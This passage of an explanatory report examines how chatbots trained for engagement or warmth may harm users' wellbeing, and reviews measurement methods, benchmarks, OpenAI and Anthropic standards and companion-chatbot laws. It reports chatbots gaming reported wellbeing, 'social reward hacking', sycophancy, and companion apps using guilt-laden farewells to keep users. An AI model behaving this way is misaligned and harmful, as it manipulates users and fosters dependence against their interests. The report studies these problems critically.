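A weighted sum can give the same warmth as a floor if the developer happens to choose the right weight. Maximizing R + 1.8W also gives a warmth of 0.34. But suppose the company moves into a market where ratings respond twice as strongly to warmth, so that R = 60 + 80w − 80w². The same weighted sum now gives a warmth of 0.39, and wellbeing drops to about 50.1, because the larger gain in ratings outweighs the loss in wellbeing. With the floor, warmth stays at 0.34. In training, a developer can enforce a floor by increasing the weight on wellbeing when wellbeing falls below the floor and reducing it when wellbeing is above the floor.

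A wellbeing floor makes no difference if warmth doesn't affect wellbeing. In the UK trial, the estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, give or take 0.05. If a developer had required only that users be no more than 0.1 standard deviations worse off, the relationship-seeking chatbots would have passed. The developer would have had to run the trial, but could still have chosen the strength of relationship-seeking that people liked most.

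Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash, describes a similar approach in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). One model reads a finished conversation and predicts whether the user will come back. The company trains its chatbot to raise that prediction, within limits set by other signals related to users' welfare. To compare versions, it had each one continue the same 1,500 real conversations, with a simulated user in place of the real one. The company uses a version trained this way in its product.

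The long-term outcome in this work is still retention. Slingshot also reports how many words users write per message, as a measure of how much they disclose. Among people seeking companionship on Character.AI, those who disclosed more reported lower wellbeing, so more disclosure does not necessarily mean that a conversation is helping. No developer appears to have published a large-scale test of a model trained on wellbeing that real users reported weeks or months after their conversations.

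### Noisy surveys and gamed answers

One reason may be that wellbeing is hard to measure precisely. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, telling an average of 50.5 from one of 50 takes about 25,000 people per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but a small one could not. The company would also have to decide what to do when a result is unclear. With small trials, launching any version not proven to fall below the floor will let harmful versions through, while requiring proof that every version is above the floor will block good ones.

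A floor on average wellbeing also fails to protect a minority, since a product that helps most users slightly and badly harms a few can still meet it. The developer could set a separate floor for people at risk, but if they are 5% of users, a random sample of all users has to be 20 times as large as the number of at-risk people it needs to include.

The chatbot might also learn to raise users' reported wellbeing without improving their lives. If the developer judges wellbeing from what users write in the chat, the chatbot could steer them away from discussing their problems or get them to say they feel better. The developer can make this harder by running the surveys outside the chat. It can also leave some measures out of training, such as how often users see friends, and check whether those measures improve too. These steps don't fully solve the problem, because a user who believes a chatbot's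 flattering account of their life may sincerely report that it is going well.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. They accept that follow-up surveys can be biased and sparse, and that running them at scale could encourage companies to collect data intrusively. They therefore propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who agree, and using the surveys for evaluation before training on any of them. They add that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can have long-term effects on users' lives that nobody checks.

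Asking only people who agree protects privacy, but it makes the results less representative. The analysis of the month-long ChatGPT trial included only 39% of the people who enrolled, even though they had signed up for a study.

### Giving each reply its share of the credit

A person who gets 20 replies a day gets about 600 in a month, and a single wellbeing score can't show which of them helped.

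Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. Telling them that the other person is probably just busy may be a perfectly good reply once. Over several weeks, the same reassurance can keep them from facing the truth, although no single reply looks bad. The paper suggests three ways of training on such effects:

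- The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another perspective. Researchers would first have to check that this behaviour improves people's lives.
- A more expensive option is to train a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes, such as how much the user later regretted a decision.

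Other researchers have tried to give credit to individual replies by simulating the user's state of mind. *MICA* (2026) represents that state as a point whose distance from zero shows how much emotional support the user still needs, and rewards a reply for reducing the distance. A reply that moves a very distressed user from 10 to 7 gains 3 points, while one that moves a nearly content user from 2 to 3 loses a point. A reward based only on the final distance would favour the second reply, even though it made the user feel worse.

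A reply can also have benefits that appear only later. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) therefore simulates several more turns of the conversation before scoring a reply. It also adjusts how much soothing counts relative to guidance as the simulated user's needs change. This could teach a chatbot to be very warm when someone is upset and more direct once they are ready to act, which a fixed level of warmth would not allow.

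Both methods depend on the simulated user reacting as a real one would, and neither covers the user's life beyond the conversation. *PRMB* (2026) points out that few studies have checked whether the reward models used for counselling chatbots reflect the long-term goals of therapy.

### Socioaffective alignment

All these methods assume the developer knows what to aim for. Kirk and Summerfield argue that a chatbot can change the target, because long relationships with AI alter what people want and how they judge it. They call for socioaffective alignment, which means making AI serve people's goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, and so gets higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

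This complicates the case for delayed ratings. A user who has spent six months with a very warm chatbot may have come to expect constant reassurance, and may therefore give a low rating to a chatbot that offers less. They know more about the product than they did on the first day, but it has also influenced their standards.

As a steadier guide, Kirk and Summerfield suggest three basic psychological needs:

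- **Competence:** being able to master tasks and change one's circumstances. A chatbot that writes every difficult message for someone may please them while leaving them less able to write one.
- **Autonomy:** making choices that are truly one's own. A chatbot that users feel close to could have more influence over those choices.
- **Relatedness:** feeling that one belongs and is connected to others. A warm chatbot might meet part of this need, but it could also make human relationships seem like too much effort.

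The needs can conflict, and the paper gives no formula for weighing them. For example, it leaves open how much present comfort should count against future wellbeing. It also reports no training experiment. A developer could still use it to choose what to measure. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, a question about relatedness to people might have detected the shift towards confiding in AI, which the loneliness scores did not.

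### Tests of support for wellbeing and autonomy

Benchmarks are faster than following real users. They score a model's behaviour in set situations, so a developer can run them before every release. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced a benchmark with 1,229 questions covering seven areas of life, including close relationships, happiness, and meaning and purpose. Language models acting as experts judge the open-ended answers.

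In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) have since combined 26 benchmarks into a much larger one that uses conversations instead of single questions. It tests for 809 kinds of behaviour, 460 of them desirable, such as encouraging human relationships, and 349 harmful, such as encouraging excessive use. A language model plays the user for six turns and tries to make the chatbot fail. In one scenario, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course presses the chatbot to decide for them. A good chatbot keeps inviting them to weigh up their own interests, even after they mention the deadline is close.

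Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots behave harmfully in ordinary conversations. A language model judged the results, and its verdict matched that of most human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

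Benchmarks like this measure whether a chatbot does what experts think is good for people, which makes them another kind of surrogate. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that research must ultimately relate such behaviour to real human outcomes. Six turns are also too few to show attachment growing over a month. To validate the benchmark, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots with high and low scores and compare their wellbeing several months later.

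### Paternalism and user choice

Experts' ideas of a good life are also open to dispute. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) judges AI by a standard that many people share and many don't. Questionnaires also rely on assumptions about wellbeing. The WHO-5 gives a higher score to someone who has felt cheerful, but a person grieving for a parent may not want to feel cheerful yet. A company that trains for wellbeing could override what adults have chosen for themselves, and its chatbot could become preachy.

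Anderson and colleagues reply that people should choose such a mode for themselves and be able to overrule its advice or return to the ordinary mode at any time. Users would pick a role for the chatbot, such as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks things through with them or a coach who challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence.

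A company that sets warmth by ratings is also choosing for its users, so leaving things as they are isn't neutral. But offering users a choice has limits, because few people change default settings, and those most attached to a warm chatbot may be the least likely to try a wellbeing mode. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people.

Choice matters more if people differ in how much warmth suits them. Suppose the invented wellbeing curve is the average of two equally large groups. Group A does best with no warmth, and group B does best at 0.4:

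A: W = 50 − 25w²

B: W = 50 + 20w − 25w²

| How warmth is set | Group A | Group B | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0.5, the level with the highest ratings | 43.75 | 53.75 | 48.75 |
| Everyone gets 0.34, the level that meets the floor | 47.1 | 53.9 | 50.5 |
| Each group gets the level that is best for it | 50 | 54 | 52 |

The floor helps group A but still leaves it almost three points worse off than with no warmth. A menu could do better than any single setting, but only if people choose according to how the chatbot affects their lives. If everyone picks the level they enjoy most, and that level is 0.5 for both groups, the result is the same as in the first row.

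The wording of the menu might affect which of these happens. In the recommendation experiment, participants whose recommendations were based on their ideal preferences felt better off than those whose recommendations were based on their actual preferences. A chatbot could similarly ask new users how they would like it to affect their lives over the next year, instead of asking which of two replies they prefer. It could ask again every few months, though its influence might have changed their answers by then.

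## Company standards and laws that limit optimizing for engagement

A developer has to write down which replies foster dependence before it can train a chatbot to avoid them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published standards that cover this, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for companion chatbots. The standards go further than most of the laws, but the companies measure compliance mainly by what their chatbots say rather than by how users fare.

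### From a written rule to a training signal

OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it an interface, not an implementation, because it describes the behaviour the company wants without specifying how to produce it. For sensitive subjects, OpenAI also writes more detailed guides that describe the relevant kinds of conversation and good and bad replies.

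Developers commonly give such a text to a language model, along with a conversation and a reply, and ask the model to grade how well the reply complies. They can use the score as a reward in training, or as a test result for a finished model before release. Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, has a model compare pairs of replies against written principles, then trains a preference model on its choices.

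The effect of a standard depends on how much weight its score gets. Suppose a user writes, "You're the only one I can talk to." Reply A says, "I'm always here, and I'd miss you if you left." Reply B is kind too, but asks whether there is a friend the user used to confide in. In this invented example, A scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.2 for compliance with the standard, while B scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher total:

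total = approval + k × compliance

B wins only if k is above about 0.43. Two companies, one using k = 1 and the other k = 0.3, could publish the same standard and train their chatbots to give opposite replies. Readers could not tell from the standard which value of k each company used.

OpenAI says that models can also depart from the Spec because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches something that contradicts it, or fails to cover unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a rule in the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what ChatGPT does.

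### OpenAI on engagement

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI still tracks another engagement metric, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness, and it hopes that people it helps will subscribe. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT circulated a target of raising daily users by 5%.

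In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also promised that ChatGPT would stop answering questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and instead help people weigh up the decision. That would address the problem seen in Claude users who handed over their moral judgements, though users might well rate such help lower than a straight answer.

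The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a firmer rule, which forbids the model to pursue any goal of its own, including revenue for OpenAI. Neither users nor developers can override it. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should tell them that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI has since described the rule as a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

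The phrase leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. Session length alone can't determine that, as Kleinberg's model of social media showed. OpenAI would need another measure to apply its rule, and it hasn't said what that measure is.

The rule also seems to give other companies some room to optimize for engagement. It bars goals that don't come from the model's instructions, but a developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can write those instructions. The developer could probably ask the model to keep conversations lively. OpenAI separately prohibits manipulating people or undermining their autonomy, so the hard cases fall between lively conversation and manipulation, such as a character that always has something more to say.

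### Warmth as a default

Early in 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". By March 2026, the company treated tone as a weak default, which the model can change based on what a user seems to like. Truthfulness and objectivity were stronger defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. The model may therefore show more affection to a user who responds well to it, but it should not become more agreeable unless the user explicitly asks. Where warmth conflicts with honesty, OpenAI said the model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy.

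This is a sensible way to separate warmth from sycophancy in theory. Separating them in training may be harder, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained for warmth alone also became more likely to affirm false beliefs.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The model should serve what people intend, avoid harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. The model still shouldn't infer that someone wants a one-sided answer just because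 it thinks they would like to hear one.

So the new Spec leaves the amount of warmth largely to users' preferences. This is reasonable if warmth has no effect on wellbeing, as the UK trial's average results suggest. If warmth does affect wellbeing, few of the Spec's rules would stop an honest chatbot from becoming warmer than is good for someone.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need it. The model should consider how a user might respond after thinking more carefully, for example about an angry email they are about to send. But it would be paternalistic for the model to treat its guess about what they would think as a decision they have made. This is close to Kleinberg's distinction between the impulsive and reflective selves, except that the chatbot can ask users what they want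 on reflection.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, regrets that the revision removed instructions to be kind and to love humanity, and argues that these were never matters of style. A chatbot that is warm because it is meant to care about the user has a reason to be less soothing when soothing would do harm. Matching a preferred style gives it no such reason. The new value of care may replace those instructions, but Newsroom America's summary describes it in more professional terms, such as attending to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on.

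### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI has published more about reliance than about warmth. Its October 2025 guide on reliance separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Talking to ChatGPT often and enjoying it is therefore not necessarily a concern. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and related work on mental health by writing ideal replies, rating models' replies and advising on the approach.

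The company then reported three measurements of how often its updated GPT-5 model gave replies that fell short on reliance.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | From 49% of replies to 2% |
| Clinicians' ratings, also on difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |

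The percentages in the second row come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which gives scores of 0.507 and 0.976 for replies that met the standard. That is a 95% reduction in failures, more than twice the reduction that clinicians found. The different comparison models don't easily explain the gap, because OpenAI had already said that the August model was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. Clinicians comparing the updated model with the August one might therefore have found an even smaller improvement.

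The automated test probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to judge it. A model can learn to satisfy a guide more thoroughly than it satisfies an experienced psychiatrist. The clinicians' figure may understate the improvement, because they often disagreed about which replies were undesirable, and a better model can't remove failures that are differences of opinion. The true improvement could lie anywhere between the two figures, but all three measurements show improvement.

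OpenAI gives an example of the kind of reply the standard rewards. When a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people, ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and points out that people can surprise and challenge them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply is warm and encourages human contact, but Chai's method would also have rewarded the closing question for keeping the conversation going. The clinicians judged replies like this one by their content, and nobody reported whether the users went on to see their friends.

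OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models, so a model that encourages users to rely on it emotionally can now fail a test even if users like the model. But OpenAI still adjusts tone in response to user approval. In its 2026 release notes, it described an update to GPT-5.2 Instant as more measured in tone, and said that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback about problems that benchmarks often miss.

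### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 that addresses engagement more directly than the Model Spec does. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to.

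Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping them find support elsewhere. The criterion in OpenAI's guide is instead harm to the rest of the person's life. The two tests could give different results for a contented recluse who talks to a chatbot every evening and would defend the habit after careful thought.

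Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's. Rules are easier to test because two readers can usually agree on whether a reply broke one. A standard such as being like a good friend is harder to test, but it covers situations that no rule anticipated.

Anthropic's published measurements suggest that Claude often falls short when people seek personal guidance. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted by Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Rates were lower for the other subjects studied. Relationships are also where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for disempowerment. Outsiders can use such figures to hold the company to account. But the figures, like OpenAI's tests, cover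 only the conversations and not how the relationships turned out.

Neither company has published a release test that follows users for weeks, although OpenAI and MIT have run a month-long trial that measured loneliness and dependence. OpenAI could repeat that trial with its models from before and after its work on reliance. This would show whether 80% fewer bad replies affects users' loneliness or dependence.

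### What the laws require

Some rules in companion chatbot laws restrict designing a chatbot to create dependence. Others require disclosure, reminders or emergency procedures, but do not limit what the company optimizes for.

| Law or proposal | Limits on designing for dependence | Disclosure, breaks and crises |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | None | Regular notices that the chatbot is not human; a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts |
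| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | None | Notice where users might be misled; a published suicide-prevention procedure; break reminders for minors every three hours |
| Washington State's House Bill 2225 (introduced January 2026) | Bars manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship with minors | Notices that the chatbot is not human; crisis procedures |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI (December 2025) | Bars making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal | Reminders after two hours of continuous use; crisis procedures |

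California considered two limits on designing companion chatbots for engagement, but neither became law. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. A separate bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of safety or validation ahead of facts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

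The rules that survived would do little about the effects described in earlier sections. In the UK trial, attachment to relationship-seeking chatbots grew with 5–10 minutes of conversation a day, so a reminder after three hours would never have appeared. A notice that the chatbot isn't human wouldn't have told participants anything new either. Crisis procedures could save lives, but they apply only once someone is already in danger.

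Washington's bill is more specific. Its examples of manipulation include praising excessively to build attachment, prompting a young user to come back for companionship, and acting lonely or abandoned when they try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells like this last example on five companion apps. China's draft also covers adults, and would require a service to stop when the user asks to leave.

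### Should the law regulate the objective?

The best argument for regulating what companies optimize for is that training for engagement can produce harmful behaviour, such as clingy farewells, even if no one intended it. A rule against one kind of farewell may only lead the chatbot to use another. A rule on optimization that applied to all companies would also protect a company that gives up some engagement from losing users to one that doesn't.

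The first difficulty is proving harm. The UK trial found no average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health after a month, so it does not support a ban on warm companions. The case for restrictions is stronger for children, for whom there is less evidence and more reason for caution. It is also stronger for behaviour such as pressuring people to stay, which is objectionable whether or not it measurably harms them.

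Training targets are also hard to inspect, because a regulator would need to see how the company weights its various scores. Even with that access, a ban that covered only training would miss a company that builds ten versions of a model and releases whichever one brings people back most often. OpenAI chose to release HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, after it did well on measures that included daily return. Regulators can demand internal documents, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion products. But a memo about increasing daily use doesn't show whether the company planned to make the product better or harder to stop using.

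A broad ban would also catch useful products. People used Therabot for more than six hours on average, and their depression improved. A language tutor has good reason to encourage students to return every day. China's draft avoids some of this overreach by targeting dependence instead of engagement, but a company can say that it never intended to create dependence. That may be true if the behaviour emerged from training. Washington's reference to praise "designed" to build attachment raises the same problem.

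Rules about observable behaviour are easier to enforce. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 staged goodbyes per app to find large differences between companies, and a regulator could repeat that audit every year without seeing any training data. The audit would not detect attachment that grows slowly through ordinary kindness. A law could address this by requiring the largest companion services to run randomized trials of major changes and publish the effects on loneliness and social contact. Companies would still be free to pursue engagement.
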